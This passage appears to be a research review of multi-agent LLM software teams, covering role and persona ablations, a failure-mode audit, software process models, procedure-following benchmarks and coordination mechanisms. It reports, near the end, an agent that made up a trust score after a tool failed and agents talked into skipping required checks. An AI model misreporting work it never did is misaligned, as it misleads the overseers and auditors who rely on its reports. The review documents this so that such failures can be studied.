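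This experiment covered only two tasks, so a change of one grade on one program moves the average by half a point. The order in which roles are added also matters, since adding a project manager raised executability by 1.5 points in a team with an architect but not at all in a team without one. A task list may only be useful once there is a design to divide up, but two tasks are too few to tell.

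The engineer's complete failure is also surprising, because in ChatDev's test a single agent on the weaker GPT-3.5 produced a running program for 36% of requests. MetaGPT's engineer normally works from a design and a task list, so without them it may do worse than an agent set up to work alone.

When Hong and colleagues removed a role, they also removed its document and its step in the procedure. Their results show that the combination of role, document and step helped on these two tasks, but not whether the titles mattered, because they didn't test an untitled agent writing the same documents.

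*ChatDev* comes closer to answering that question. The paper stopped the chain of meetings at different points and, in separate runs, removed either the clarifying questions or all the roles. To remove the roles, it deleted the role text from the agents' instructions but kept the phases.

| Version of ChatDev | Completeness | Executability | Consistency | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stops after writing the code | 0.4100 | 0.7700 | 0.7958 | 0.2512 |
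| Stops after completing the code | 0.6250 | 0.7400 | 0.7978 | 0.3690 |
| Stops after review | 0.5750 | 0.8100 | 0.7980 | 0.3717 |
| Full procedure | 0.5600 | 0.8800 | 0.8021 | 0.3953 |
| No clarifying questions | 0.4700 | 0.8400 | 0.7983 | 0.3094 |
| No roles | 0.5400 | 0.5800 | 0.7385 | 0.2212 |

Most of the improvement along the chain came from the step that fills in unfinished functions. Review added almost nothing to overall quality because more programs ran after it, but more also contained placeholders. Testing then raised executability by another seven points. The most common error at that stage was a missing software module (45.76% of errors), which is easy to find by running the program.

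Removing the roles reduced quality from 0.3953 to 0.2212, a larger drop than from removing the clarifying questions or stopping the chain at any point. The three component scores reported for the version without roles multiply to 0.2313, not 0.2212, but the drop is more than 40% with either figure. The scores for the version without clarifying questions have a similar mismatch.

### Was it the job title or the instructions?

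ChatDev's role text contained more than job titles. One programmer's role included a preference for graphical interfaces, and without it the agent wrote programs that users operate by typing commands. Another role described a careful reviewer who looks for bugs. Without that description, the reviewer's comments became more general and the programmer changed less of the code.

Qian and colleagues concluded that assigning roles is important, but their results fit equally well with the simpler explanation that agents do better work when they are told what to do. An agent could follow a design requirement such as "Prefer a graphical interface" without being called a programmer, and an instruction to search for endless loops is useful to any agent that reads code.

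Losing the preference for graphical interfaces probably doesn't explain the whole fall in quality. The largest drop was in the share of programs that ran, from 88% to 58%, and graphical programs are not usually easier to get running than command-line ones. The loss of specific review instructions is a more likely cause, though Qian and colleagues didn't test the two instructions separately.

Separating the effect of job titles from that of detailed instructions would require four versions of the company: one with both, one with only titles, one with only instructions, and one with neither. Qian and colleagues ran only the first and last. If the version with only instructions did as well as the one with both, the titles would be unnecessary.

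The team experiments by Dong and colleagues and by Chen and colleagues also suggest that an agent's role title has little effect when its work stays the same.

### Do personas make a model more accurate?

Researchers have tested job titles more thoroughly on single models than on teams. *When "A Helpful Assistant" Is Not Really Helpful* (Zheng, Pei and colleagues, 2023) tested 162 personas, which are descriptions of who the model should be, such as "You are a lawyer". The personas included 112 occupations, as well as family members, friends and kinds of AI. Models from four families answered 2,410 multiple-choice questions on subjects such as law, medicine and computer science, both with each persona and with a prompt that contained only the question.

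No persona improved accuracy by a statistically significant amount over the plain question. Most made no measurable difference, and some lowered accuracy. Personas that matched the subject, such as a lawyer for legal questions, were about 0.4 percentage points more accurate than unrelated ones. This difference was statistically reliable but too small to matter in practice.

Zheng and colleagues found that choosing the best persona for each question would raise accuracy considerably. But this requires knowing the right answers beforehand, and with 162 personas answering each multiple-choice question, at least one will often be right by luck. When the researchers tried to predict the best persona from the question, most of their methods did little better than picking one at random.

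More recently, Luz de Araujo, Röttger and colleagues (2025) reported somewhat more favourable results for expert personas in *Principled Personas*. They tested nine models on 27 sets of questions involving facts, reasoning and mathematics. The persona helped or made no significant difference on 78% to 100% of the sets, depending on the model and the type of expert. The best result came from Llama-3.1-70B, which improved on 37% of the sets and got worse on none when its persona named a fairly specific field. But when the persona had a very narrow specialism, Gemma-2-27B got worse on 22% of the sets, twice as many as it improved on.

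The same models were sensitive to details that should have been irrelevant. When Luz de Araujo and colleagues assigned them a name or favourite colour, accuracy fell by almost 30 percentage points in the worst case. That figure reflects the most harmful name or colour for each set of questions, so the typical effect is smaller. The finding is still a reason for caution with systems such as MetaGPT, which gives its agents names as well as jobs. Instructions designed to prevent these drops in accuracy worked only in the largest and most capable models.

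Neither study tested whether personas help agents write software together. Answering a factual question mostly requires knowledge, and a title can't give a model knowledge it lacks. In a company of agents, a title might affect what an agent pays attention to or which kind of document it writes. The persona studies are therefore evidence against the idea that calling a model an expert makes it one, but they don't settle whether a short title can usefully replace a longer list of duties.

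### An outside audit

Developers' own tests mostly show how often a system succeeds. Cemri, Pan and colleagues, based mainly at the University of California, Berkeley, studied how these systems fail in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (2025). They examined seven systems, including MetaGPT, ChatDev, and teams for mathematics, software repair and general computer tasks.

Six expert annotators started without a fixed list of errors. They read execution traces, the complete records of what the agents wrote and did during a task. They described each problem they found, compared it with earlier ones and grouped similar problems together, until further traces revealed no new kinds. This approach, called grounded theory, comes from the social sciences. The analysis covered about 150 traces, which averaged more than 15,000 lines each.

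To find out whether other people could apply the resulting list consistently, three annotators labelled the same small sets of traces independently. They discussed their disagreements, rewrote unclear definitions and repeated the exercise. Their final agreement was 0.88 on Cohen's kappa, a measure that allows for agreement by chance:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the share of labels on which two people agree and *p*ₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance. If they agree on 94% of labels and would agree on 50% by chance, kappa is 0.44 divided by 0.50, or 0.88. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

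Reading every trace by hand would have taken too long, so Cemri and colleagues had OpenAI's o1 model apply the list to a larger collection. Its agreement with the human experts was lower, at 0.77. The conference version of *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* covers more than 1,600 labelled traces, so the frequencies below come largely from the model's labels and are less certain than the 0.88 suggests.

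### Fourteen ways to fail

The final list has 14 failure modes in three groups. The percentages are shares of all the failures found, and one trace can contain several.

| Failure mode | What happens | Share of failures |
|---|---|---|
| **System design** | | **44.2%** |
| Disobeying the task | The result breaks a requirement in the request | 11.8% |
| Disobeying the role | An agent does another agent's job | 1.5% |
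| Repeating steps | The team redoes finished work | 15.7% |
| Losing the history | An agent forgets recent parts of the conversation | 2.8% |
| Not knowing when to stop | The agents continue after they should have finished | 12.4% |
| **Misalignment between agents** | | **32.3%** |
| Resetting the conversation | A discussion starts again for no good reason | 2.2% |
| Not asking for clarification | An agent guesses when information is missing | 6.8% |
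| Derailing | The team drifts away from the task | 7.4% |
| Withholding information | An agent doesn't pass on something important | 0.85% |
| Ignoring another agent | An agent disregards advice or results it received | 1.9% |
| Acting against its own reasoning | An agent reaches one conclusion and does something else | 13.2% |
| **Checking the result** | | **23.5%** |
| Stopping too early | The team finishes before the work is done | 6.2% |
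| Missing or partial checks | Nobody checks an important part of the result | 8.2% |
| Wrong checks | A check approves something faulty | 9.1% |

Only 1.5% of failures came from agents disobeying their roles, as ChatDev's chief product officer sometimes did by making final decisions that belonged to the CEO. Failures that concerned the procedure more than the job descriptions were far more common. Repeating finished work and not knowing when to stop together made up over a quarter of all failures.

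Other failures occurred even though the team had received the full request. When Cemri and colleagues asked ChatDev for the word game Wordle, it wrote a program with a small, fixed list of words. When they then asked for a version without a fixed word bank, ChatDev still used one. Its chess program passed basic checks, such as whether the code compiled, but contained errors that made it unusable. The reviewers had not tested it properly against the rules of chess.

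The list of failure modes reflects the kind of system that Cemri and colleagues studied. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) examines agents that each keep their own private information and argues that three of the 14 modes don't arise there: repeating steps, losing the history and resetting the conversation. All three require the agents to share one process. Teams with private information have their own problems, such as an agent never discovering that another has an ability it needs. The failure frequencies from MetaGPT, ChatDev and similar systems may therefore be a poor guide to teams with a different structure.

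### MetaGPT and ChatDev compared again

The audit also provides an independent comparison of the two companies. When both ran GPT-4o on the same programming tasks, MetaGPT had 60% to 68% fewer failures than ChatDev in the first two groups, system design and misalignment between agents, but 1.56 times as many failures in checking the result.

The pattern fits how the two systems work. MetaGPT's fixed documents leave agents fewer chances to repeat themselves or misunderstand one another. ChatDev spends more of its procedure on review and testing, which gives it more chances to notice faults. The comparison can't prove either explanation, because the systems differ in many other ways, but it suggests that neither company is better overall, since each was weaker at a different part of the job.

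Counts of failures also don't show whether a team succeeded. A team may repeat a step three times and still deliver a working program, or get one check wrong and deliver a broken one.

### Better roles or another check?

Cemri and colleagues then tried to repair ChatDev in two ways, using 32 programming tasks. The original system completed 25.0% of them correctly.

The first repair was to rewrite the agents' role instructions. In the original system, the chief product officer sometimes ended a discussion with the CEO before they had covered all the requirements, so the new instructions let only the more senior agent end a conversation. They also told the agents responsible for checking to look for unusual cases specific to the task. The success rate rose to 34.4%.

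The second repair changed the procedure. After the last phase, the team returned to the work and made further changes until the CTO agent confirmed that it had dealt with the reviewers' comments, up to a maximum number of rounds. This raised the success rate to 40.6%.

The original ChatDev got eight of the 32 programs right, compared with 11 when its roles were rewritten and 13 with the added check. A gain of three programs could easily be chance, and even a gain of five is weak evidence of improvement. On HumanEval, the original already solved 89.6% of the tasks, and the better of the two repairs raised that to only 91.5%.

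The rewritten roles changed the agents' duties but not their job titles, so the gain, if real, came from clearer rules about who could end a discussion and what to check. Even with the added check, ChatDev failed on 19 of the 32 tasks. The check depended on the CTO agent's judgement, and that agent could approve a faulty program just as the reviewers had approved the chess game.

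## Does copying a human work process improve the output?

Cemri and colleagues made two repairs to ChatDev, one to its roles and one to its procedure, which raises the question of whether the order of the work matters more than who does it. Software engineers have several standard ways of ordering their work, and three groups of researchers have built teams of agents around them. In most of their experiments, testing the code and sending the failures back to the programmer helped. Requirements and design documents added little, and on longer tasks the whole procedure often produced fewer correct programs than a single prompt.

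### Four processes as sequences of agent steps

The waterfall model, which Dong and colleagues' team and ChatDev follow, goes through requirements, design, coding and testing in that order. The V-model keeps this order but divides testing into three stages, each of which checks the work of an earlier stage. Unit tests come first, then integration tests check whether the pieces of code fit together as the design intended, and finally acceptance tests check whether the product meets the requirements.

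In test-driven development (TDD), a team writes the tests before the code. For Gomoku, the tester would write the test for a diagonal win before the programmer wrote the code that detects it. Agile development splits a project into short rounds, so the team can use what it learned in one round to plan the next. In Scrum, a widely used form of agile development, these rounds are called sprints, and a scrum master runs the meetings.

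| Process | Order of the agents' steps |
|---|---|
| Waterfall | Requirements → design → code → tests |
| V-model | Requirements → design → code → unit tests → integration tests → acceptance tests |
| TDD | Requirements → design → tests → code → run the tests |
| Scrum | Meeting → requirements → design → code → tests → meeting, then another sprint if needed |

*SOEN-101* (Lin, Kim and Chen, 2024) builds waterfall, test-driven development (TDD) and Scrum teams from the same four agents: a requirement engineer, an architect, a developer and a tester. In the Scrum version, all four read the task and comment on it in a shared channel. A fifth agent, the scrum master, turns the discussion into a task list for each role. The four then work in waterfall order and meet again to decide whether to release the code or repair it.

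In all three versions, other agents review each document before the work moves on. The tester writes and runs its own tests, and the developer has up to three rounds to fix code that fails them. If the code still fails, the team restarts the whole process.

### Short functions: testing did most of the work

Lin and colleagues ran the three processes on GPT-3.5, so their scores are now only of historical interest. They used the original versions of HumanEval and MBPP, plus a version of each with around 100 tests per task. The table shows the average pass@1 over five runs, in per cent.

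| Method | HumanEval | HumanEval, more tests | MBPP | MBPP, more tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single prompt | 64.4 | 49.8 | 77.5 | 53.9 |
| Waterfall | 69.5 | 59.4 | 76.3 | 51.1 |
| TDD | 69.8 | 60.0 | 76.8 | 52.8 |
| Scrum | 75.2 | 65.5 | 82.5 | 56.7 |
| CodeT (no roles) | 75.7 | 66.9 | 79.9 | 56.7 |

Scrum beat the single prompt everywhere. Waterfall and TDD beat it on HumanEval but did slightly worse on MBPP.

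Lin and colleagues then removed one activity at a time. Leaving out requirements, design or code review changed pass@1 by less than three points in either direction, but leaving out testing lowered it by 12 to 39 points. Without testing, all three processes scored below the single prompt on both sets of tasks. Waterfall solved only 30.5% of HumanEval, less than half of what the single prompt solved. The documents and reviews therefore made the output worse on their own, and the processes' gains came from running the code.

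CodeT's results support this reading. The method uses no job titles or documents. The model writes several versions of a program along with some tests, and CodeT selects the version that passes the most tests. It tied with Scrum on three of the four benchmarks and lost on MBPP. Combining the two gave the best results, 79.3% on HumanEval and 83.8% on MBPP.

It is less clear why Scrum did better than waterfall. Removing the meetings, the most obvious difference between the two, lowered Scrum's score by only 1.6 points on HumanEval and 3.1 on MBPP, at most about half of its lead. The Scrum prompts also used different vocabulary, such as "user story" instead of "requirement document", and this may have affected GPT-3.5's output. Lin and colleagues did not test the wording separately.

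The processes also made the results more stable across model versions. With an early version of GPT-3.5, the single prompt solved only about 5% of MBPP, while the teams scored about as well as they did with later versions. A score that low probably reflects answers in an unusable form more than poor programming ability, as it did when Hong and colleagues reran plain GPT-4. A team that runs its own code has a chance to detect this problem.

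### Small applications: cheap programs that didn't work

Ha, Kien and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Classical Software Process Models as Coordination Mechanisms for LLM-Based Software Generation*, tested small applications rather than single functions. They set up waterfall, V-model and agile teams on the MetaGPT platform and gave them 11 projects, including Tetris, an expense tracker and a QR code generator. Each team did every project once with each of four models (GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4.1-nano and two from DeepSeek), for a total of 132 runs.

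| Median result | Waterfall | V-model | Agile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running time | 118 seconds | 226 seconds | 450 seconds |
| Tokens | 13,720 | 29,783 | 30,787 |
| Lines of code | 475 | 934 | 578 |
| Code smells | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| Manual tests failed | 100% | 90% | 40% |

Waterfall used the fewest tokens by a wide margin. The paper's text gives somewhat different token counts, with the V-model highest at 39,630, but waterfall is lowest there too.

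Waterfall was the cheapest process, but the last row gives its median failure rate as 100%, which means that at least half of its programs failed every test a person tried on them. Agile took almost four times as long, but its typical program passed more than half of the tests.

Ha and colleagues conclude that agile gave the best quality, but they call its lead tentative, with good reason. The differences in failed tests only just reached statistical significance (*p* = 0.041), and this was one of five measures. A common correction for the higher chance of a false alarm when testing five measures would require a value below 0.01. Agile programs also had the most code smells, which are signs of poor structure that make code harder to maintain.

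Ha and colleagues also measured quality by the number of bugs the agents' own tests found per test. The median was 35.6% for agile projects, 18.5% for waterfall and 8.3% for the V-model. They count the higher rate in agile's favour because it suggests better tests, but it could also mean that the agile code had more bugs.

The processes differed in more than the order of their stages. Ha and colleagues' waterfall process never returns to an earlier stage, so problems found in testing are not repaired, whereas the waterfall team in *SOEN-101* sent failures back to the developer. Agile's better results in Ha and colleagues' experiment may therefore come from the chance to correct mistakes, which a designer can add to any process, or from the extra computation. The experiment had no single-agent baseline, and one with the same number of tokens would have been a useful comparison.

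Ha and colleagues mention one earlier system, AgileCoder (2024), that also organises agents into sprints. Its developers did not compare sprints with other processes, so their work does not show whether sprints improve the output either.

### Whole classes: more consistent code, fewer correct programs

*Evaluating Software Process Models for Multi-Agent Class-Level Code Generation* (Shafin, Rafi and colleagues, 2025) did include a single prompt for comparison. It used ClassEval, a set of 100 exercises in writing a complete Python class. A class bundles data with the functions that use it, such as a shopping basket with functions to add an item and calculate the total. The functions have to work together, and an average of 33 tests check each class.

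The team used prompts adapted from *SOEN-101* and the same four roles in waterfall order, with up to three rounds of repairs. It ran on GPT-4o-mini, DeepSeek-V3 and Claude 3.5 Haiku, all small or inexpensive models that newer ones have since outperformed.

According to the paper's summary, the waterfall process lowered pass@1 by 37.8% for GPT-4o-mini and 39.8% for DeepSeek, and raised it by 9.5% for Claude. These relative changes match the average of four versions of the process, three of which leave out a stage. The full process alone lowered pass@1 by 40% for GPT-4o-mini and 30% for DeepSeek (each solved 14 fewer classes out of 100), and raised it by 5% for Claude (one more class).

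Claude seems to have gained because the full waterfall process repaired one kind of omission. When Claude answered the single prompt, 49 of its 100 answers lacked a class that the tests needed, so they failed however good the rest was. Under waterfall, only two did. Among the answers without this fault, 21 of 51 were correct with the single prompt (41%), compared with 22 of 98 under waterfall (22%). These two groups cover different tasks, and the tasks with missing classes may have been harder. Still, one extra line in the prompt might also have prevented the omission, and without that fault to repair, Claude may have got worse under waterfall, as the other two models did.

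Waterfall made the code more uniform, but not better in every respect. Shafin and colleagues counted problems per ten lines using SonarQube, a program that scans code without running it. Under the full process, inconsistent style became less common with all three models, by 36%, 18% and 5%. Problems that make code hard to maintain barely changed. Problems that make it hard to adapt became more common with every model, and nearly five times as common with GPT-4o-mini, though from a very low starting point.

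### Which stage made the difference?

The paper's summary is inconsistent about which version was least correct. It describes the complete process as having the lowest correctness, but also describes the version without testing as having the poorest results. In the detailed results, the least correct version depends on the model.

| Classes solved out of 100 | GPT-4o-mini | DeepSeek-V3 | Claude 3.5 Haiku |
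|---|---|---|---|
| Single prompt | 35 | 46 | 21 |
| Full waterfall | 21 | 32 | 22 |
| Without requirements | 23 | 29 | 24 |
| Without design | 21 | 31 | 29 |
| Without testing | 22 | 19 | 17 |

For DeepSeek and Claude, the version without testing was clearly the worst. For GPT-4o-mini, the full process tied for last with the version without a design stage, but all four versions were within two tasks of each other. Shafin and colleagues produced one answer per task for each version, so differences this small could easily be chance.

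DeepSeek's drop from 32 to 19 classes is harder to attribute to chance, and it agrees with what Lin and colleagues found on shorter tasks. Testing was the only stage that clearly helped these two models. Claude did best without the design stage, at 29 classes, but removing it didn't help the other models.

Testing made up for only part of the damage that the rest of the procedure had done. DeepSeek with testing still solved 14 fewer classes than DeepSeek with no process.

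### How a procedure can turn correct code into incorrect code

Each document in a chain gives an agent another chance to add something the user did not ask for. Suppose a user wants a function that returns the average of a list of numbers. The requirement engineer adds that the numbers must be positive, the architect plans a check for this, and the developer writes it. The function now rejects a list of winter temperatures that it would have averaged correctly without the check.

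When Shafin and colleagues read the failed programs, they found that none of the three models had written overly strict input checks with the single prompt. Under the full process, GPT-4o-mini did so in nine cases and the other two models in six each. Leaving out any one stage did not remove the problem, so it probably doesn't come from a single document.

The way information passes between roles may make such faults harder to notice. In this team, the architect works from the requirements document, the developer from the design, and the tester from the original task. The developer therefore can't easily tell which parts of the design came from the user. The tester could expose an unnecessary check, but only if a test happens to use a value that the check rejects.

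In one example from *SOEN-101*, an MBPP task asks for a function called `my_dict` that checks whether a dictionary, a Python structure for storing pairs of items, is empty. The single prompt produced one line of code that passed the test. The waterfall and TDD teams renamed the function `is_dict_empty` and made it reject anything that was not a dictionary. Renaming it was a mistake, because other code would still call `my_dict`. The check was more defensible, since it followed the written task, but it failed the benchmark's test, which gave the function a different kind of structure.

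Mismatches of this kind affected a large share of the results. When Lin and colleagues corrected for them, all three processes could reach over 90% on every set of tasks. ClassEval has similar problems, and Shafin and colleagues found that faulty descriptions or tests were among the most common causes of failure. A benchmark can therefore make a careful process look worse than it is. In a real product, the customer may need a check that rejects bad input, although the customer should decide whether to include it.

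A wrong test can do more direct damage. Suppose the developer writes a correct leap-year function, which excludes 1900 because most years that end a century are not leap years. The tester forgets this exception and writes a test that passes only if the function counts 1900 as a leap year. The correct code fails, the tester reports a fault, and the developer deletes the exception, which makes the function wrong even though all tests now pass.

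Whether testing helps overall depends on how often it repairs faulty code and how often it breaks correct code. Let *p* be the share of programs that are correct before testing, *r* the share of faulty programs that testing repairs, and *b* the share of correct programs that it breaks. The share of correct programs then changes by

(1 − *p*) × *r* − *p* × *b*

A tester that improves a weak model's programs may make a strong model's programs worse. If half of the programs are correct at first, and testing repairs 30% of the faulty ones and breaks 10% of the correct ones, the share of correct programs rises by 10 percentage points. If 90% are correct at first, the same tester lowers the share by 6 points, because there are fewer faulty programs to repair and more correct ones to break. Better models should also write better tests and so break fewer correct programs, which means that testing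 doesn't necessarily make a strong model's results worse.

Lin and colleagues acknowledge that the agents' tests are not guaranteed to be correct, but in their experiments the repairs clearly outweighed any damage. The evidence for over-strict code is firmer, because both groups found examples of it.

### Carrying out a company's own procedure

All of these experiments used a procedure to get better code, and the team could have used a different one. Many companies already have a written procedure for a job and want an agent to follow it, so for them the main question is whether the agent can do that.

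Kulkarni (2025), in *Agent-S*, describes a system that handles messages from sellers on Flipkart, an Indian online retailer, such as questions about why a product listing is blocked. The agent's procedure is written in ordinary text, with indented lines for the branches. For a blocked listing, the agent must check the seller's account, ask for the listing's ID, look up the listing's status and then either explain the block or open a support ticket, depending on the reason for the block.

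Agent-S divides the work by function and uses no job titles. One component reads the procedure and the record so far, then chooses the next step. A second prepares that step, for example by writing the question to the seller or filling in the details for a database query. A third interprets the seller's reply and checks that it contains the information required for the step. The result is added to the record, and the cycle repeats.

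The written procedure doesn't cover failed steps, so the first component has to work out what to do. In one of Kulkarni's examples, the database did not respond and the agent repeated the query. In another, the database reported that the ID was invalid, and the agent asked the seller for it again. When a seller replied "how to find it", the agent searched the help documents, gave the answer and returned to its question. The agent ends the conversation if it has repeated the same step more than twice.

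Kulkarni tested Agent-S on 220 artificial conversations with a total of 1,221 steps. GPT-3.5 chose the right next step 56.5% of the time and GPT-4o-mini 97.8%. Conversations averaged between five and six steps, so if GPT-4o-mini's errors were spread evenly, about 88% of conversations would have no mistakes. The true share is probably higher, because Kulkarni counted every step after an overlooked failure as wrong, which concentrates the errors in fewer conversations.

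The procedures at Flipkart are short. *SOP-Bench* (Nandi, Datta and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on longer ones from 12 kinds of business, for work such as patient registration, aircraft inspection and fraud detection. Experts wrote the procedures, and each of the 2,411 tasks has a known correct result. The best combination of model and agent, based on Claude 4 Opus, completed 72.4% of the tasks on average. The best result for each procedure ranged from 100% for patient registration to less than 60% for verifying a business customer.

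The number of decisions in a procedure did not seem to be the main obstacle. Agents completed about 84% of tasks on a fraud procedure with 28 steps and 12 decision points, but only 28% on a video-labelling procedure with eight steps and two decision points. The video-labelling procedure had a longer text and came with 26 tools, of which the agent needed six. When Nandi and colleagues removed the other 20, Claude Sonnet 4.5's success rate on this procedure rose from 20.8% to 37%. A designer can often make the same change easily by giving each agent only the tools for its own step.

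Newer models were not always better. With the same kind of agent, Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 63.3%, while the older Claude 4 Opus reached 72.4%. The newest model tested, Claude Opus 4.5, came out in 2025, so current models may well do better. Still, the results are a reason to test a new model on a company's own procedures before switching.

Comparisons over time need care too. In the first version of *SOP-Bench* (2025), two agents based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet completed 27% and 48% of the tasks. In the 2026 version, agents based on the same model completed about 65%, so the improvement must come from changes to the tasks and the agents.

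A human procedure may also not be the best one for an agent. In *SupChain-Bench* (2026), a test of supply-chain tasks, the system that used tools most effectively and consistently received no written procedure and composed its own. This is a good reason to let the agent plan if a company cares only about the result, but it is of little use to a company that must follow an approved procedure.

### When the steps matter as much as the result

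Suppose a bank's agent transfers money for a caller without checking their identity. The caller turns out to be the account holder, so the customer is satisfied and the final balance is correct. The bank still has a problem, because the same behaviour would have let a thief empty the account.

*AgentOrca* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2025) is a test built around this distinction, with 663 tasks from a bank, a library, an online market, a healthcare provider and an office that issues driving licences. Before booking a driving test, for example, the agent must confirm that the applicant is at least 16 and has passed the written exam. The agent passes a task only if it breaks no rule, leaves the database in the correct state and makes every required check before acting, so an agent that skips a check fails even if it guesses correctly.

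GPT-4o passed 69% of all the tasks and Claude 3.5 Sonnet passed 49%. OpenAI's o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering, passed 92% of the healthcare tasks. Results got worse when users tried to talk the agent into ignoring a rule. These models are now old, but the scoring method is still useful because scoring only the outcome cannot detect a skipped check.

A fixed procedure is worth having, even if it doesn't improve the average result, when a skipped step could cause serious harm or when someone outside the team must be able to confirm what happened. Payments, medical records and access to personal data are typical cases. An auditor can compare the agents' actions with the procedure. If the agents divide the work differently for every task, the auditor first has to find out which agent was supposed to make each check.

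Audit records should come from the software that carries out the actions, because the agents' own documents can report work that was never done. In the first version of *SOP-Bench*, one procedure required a tool to calculate how trustworthy a user was. When the tool failed, the agent sometimes made up a score between 0 and 100 and continued. Its report would contain a number in the right place, and a reader could tell only from the tool's own log that the calculation never took place.

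Ordinary software can also enforce the most important steps. *AgentOrca* includes a second version of each environment in which code checks the rules before every action, and Li, Huang and colleagues use it to determine the right answer. A bank could put similar code between the agent and its payment system to block every transfer until the identity check succeeds. The agent could then handle the rest of the conversation more freely, because the code would still block the transfer if a caller talked the agent out of the rule.

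## How can agents coordinate without a procedure written in advance?

When no written procedure sets out in advance who will do what, each agent has to find out what the others are doing as it works. What it can find out, and how soon, depends on the communication channel the designer gives the team.

Coordination is harder for copies of one model, because they may all pick the same job if they read the same list of open jobs with the same instructions. *A Society of Researchers* (2026) warns that agents placed in a shared environment without further rules duplicate work and tend to herd. The five mechanisms below deal with this in different ways, and each has its own typical error.

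| Mechanism | What an agent sees | When it sees it | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group chat | Everything posted so far | At the start of its turn | Several agents begin the same job |
| Blackboard | Partial results, requests and criticism | When it next reads the board | An agent acts on an outdated result |
| Announced intentions | What every agent plans to do | After all have announced | Agents change their plans in the same way |
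| Task list with locks | Which tasks are free, claimed or done | When it asks for a task | A stalled agent blocks its task |
| Stigmergy | Files as others have left them | Whenever it looks | An agent misses or overwrites a change |

### An open group chat

In the simplest arrangement, every agent can post to one conversation and read all of it. Three agents writing a Gomoku game could divide the work by mutual adjustment, each choosing a part that nobody has taken. This works well as long as the agents take turns.

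Coordinating through a shared chat works less well when agents run at the same time. An agent reads the chat when its turn begins and normally can't see anything posted while it is writing. If three agents start together, each reads an empty chat, and all three may announce that they are starting on the same task, such as win detection. Taking turns prevents this, but the agents then have to wait for one another.

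Reading also takes more computation as the team grows. If each of *n* agents posts one message per round and reads everyone else's, the team reads *n*(*n* − 1) messages per round, which is 20 for five agents and 380 for twenty.

### A blackboard for partial results

A blackboard lets agents post what they have worked out so far and build on each other's posts without anyone assigning the steps. Suppose the Gomoku game misses some wins. One agent posts that every missed win includes a stone in the top row. A second reads this and adds that the board file numbers its rows from zero. A third combines the two posts and finds that the win detection starts at row one and so skips the top row.

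The idea of coordinating through a shared board goes back to Hearsay-II, a speech-recognition program that Erman and colleagues described in 1980. Its separate modules posted their guesses about sounds, words and phrases on the board.

Han and Zhang (2025), in *Exploring Advanced LLM Multi-Agent Systems Based on Blackboard Architecture*, rebuilt the design with language models. In each round, a language model called the control unit reads the board and chooses which agents will act. Each chosen agent receives the whole public board and adds a message, so the second agent in a round can use what the first has written. The agents have no other memory. Work ends when an agent called the decider judges that the board contains enough for an answer, or after four rounds. In MetaGPT's message pool, by contrast, the designer decides beforehand which documents each role reads.

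Old posts on the board can mislead agents. After one agent repairs the win detection, the report of the fault is still there, and another agent may "repair" the code again. Han and Zhang therefore included a cleaner agent that deletes useless or redundant messages. A conflict-resolver agent finds posts that contradict each other and sends the agents that wrote them to a private part of the board to discuss them. These roles exist before the task begins, but the control unit decides when each one acts.

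*LLM-Based Multi-Agent Blackboard System for Information Discovery in Data Science* (Salemi, Parmar and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that answers questions from large collections of data files. It first sorts the files into groups and gives each group to a helper agent, which studies its files in advance. When the main agent needs data, it posts a request on a shared blackboard without naming a recipient, and each helper decides whether it can contribute. For a question about forest fires, the helper with the group "NIFC Wildfire Statistics" might explain which files to load and how, while the others don't respond. The main agent doesn't need to know which helper has which files, and it can ignore any answer it receives.

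The helpers post their answers to a separate board that only the main agent can read. Salemi and colleagues did this to stop the helpers from influencing each other, but it also means that a helper can't correct another's mistake or notice that it is repeating another's work.

### Announcing intentions, then deciding again

Agents can also avoid duplicate work by each announcing a plan before any of them starts. They then read all the plans and make a final decision.

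Suppose two agents announce that they will work on the win detection and a third announces that it will work on the display, so nobody has taken the board. Everyone can now see the clash, but it is resolved only if exactly one of the two agents switches to the board. If both keep their plan, they duplicate the win detection, and if both switch, they duplicate the board.

If each agent switches independently with probability *q*, the chance that exactly one does so is

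2*q*(1 − *q*)

This is at most 50%, when *q* is one half. Three rounds at that rate would resolve the clash 87.5% of the time. Copies of one model with similar prompts may do much worse, because they are likely to reason alike and make the same choice, which puts *q* close to 0 or 1.

A tie-break rule, such as letting the agent with the lower number keep its task, solves the problem at once. The rule is a small protocol set in advance, and the agents still divide the rest of the work themselves.

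The method also delays the start, since no agent can make a final decision until the slowest one has announced its plan. And because the agents have seen only each other's plans, they won't know if one later drops its task unless they have another way to find out.

### Claiming tasks under a lock

A shared task list lets agents divide up work without negotiating. When an agent asks for a task, ordinary software briefly locks the list so no other agent can change it, writes the agent's name beside a free task and releases the lock. If two agents ask at almost the same time, the first gets the win detection. The second waits a fraction of a second and, since that task is now taken, gets the display.

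Without the lock, both agents could see that the win detection task was unclaimed. Each would then write its name, the second name would overwrite the first, and both would start work on the task.

An agent locks the list only for a moment, but it keeps its claim on a task until the task is done. If the agent crashes or gets stuck in a loop, its task stays claimed and any agent that needs the result has to wait. A designer can make claims expire after, say, 30 minutes, but then a second agent may take over a task from an agent that is slow but still working.

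Agents can also block each other if they lock the files they are editing. If one agent has locked the board file and is waiting for the display file, while another has locked the display file and is waiting for the board file, neither can continue. Programmers call this a deadlock, and one remedy is to make every agent lock files in the same order.

Locks don't ensure that the parts fit together, since two agents with undisputed tasks could still number the rows differently.

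### Stigmergy: responding to what others have left

In stigmergy, agents coordinate by changing their surroundings and responding to the changes they find there. The zoologist Pierre-Paul Grassé coined the term in 1959 to explain how termites build a nest together, with each insect reacting to what earlier builders have left.

Software agents that coordinate through their surroundings usually do so through files. *Agent stigmergy*, a glossary entry from the research institute Envisioning, describes three agents that work together without sending each other messages. A planner writes a to-do file, and a coder reads it and does the work. A tester adds any failures to a log, which the planner reads the next time it runs.

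The blog post *Coordination Without Communication* (2026) argues that coordinating through a shared folder suits large teams because agents need no direct connections. Ten agents can form 45 pairs and a hundred can form 4,950, but either team can use a single folder.

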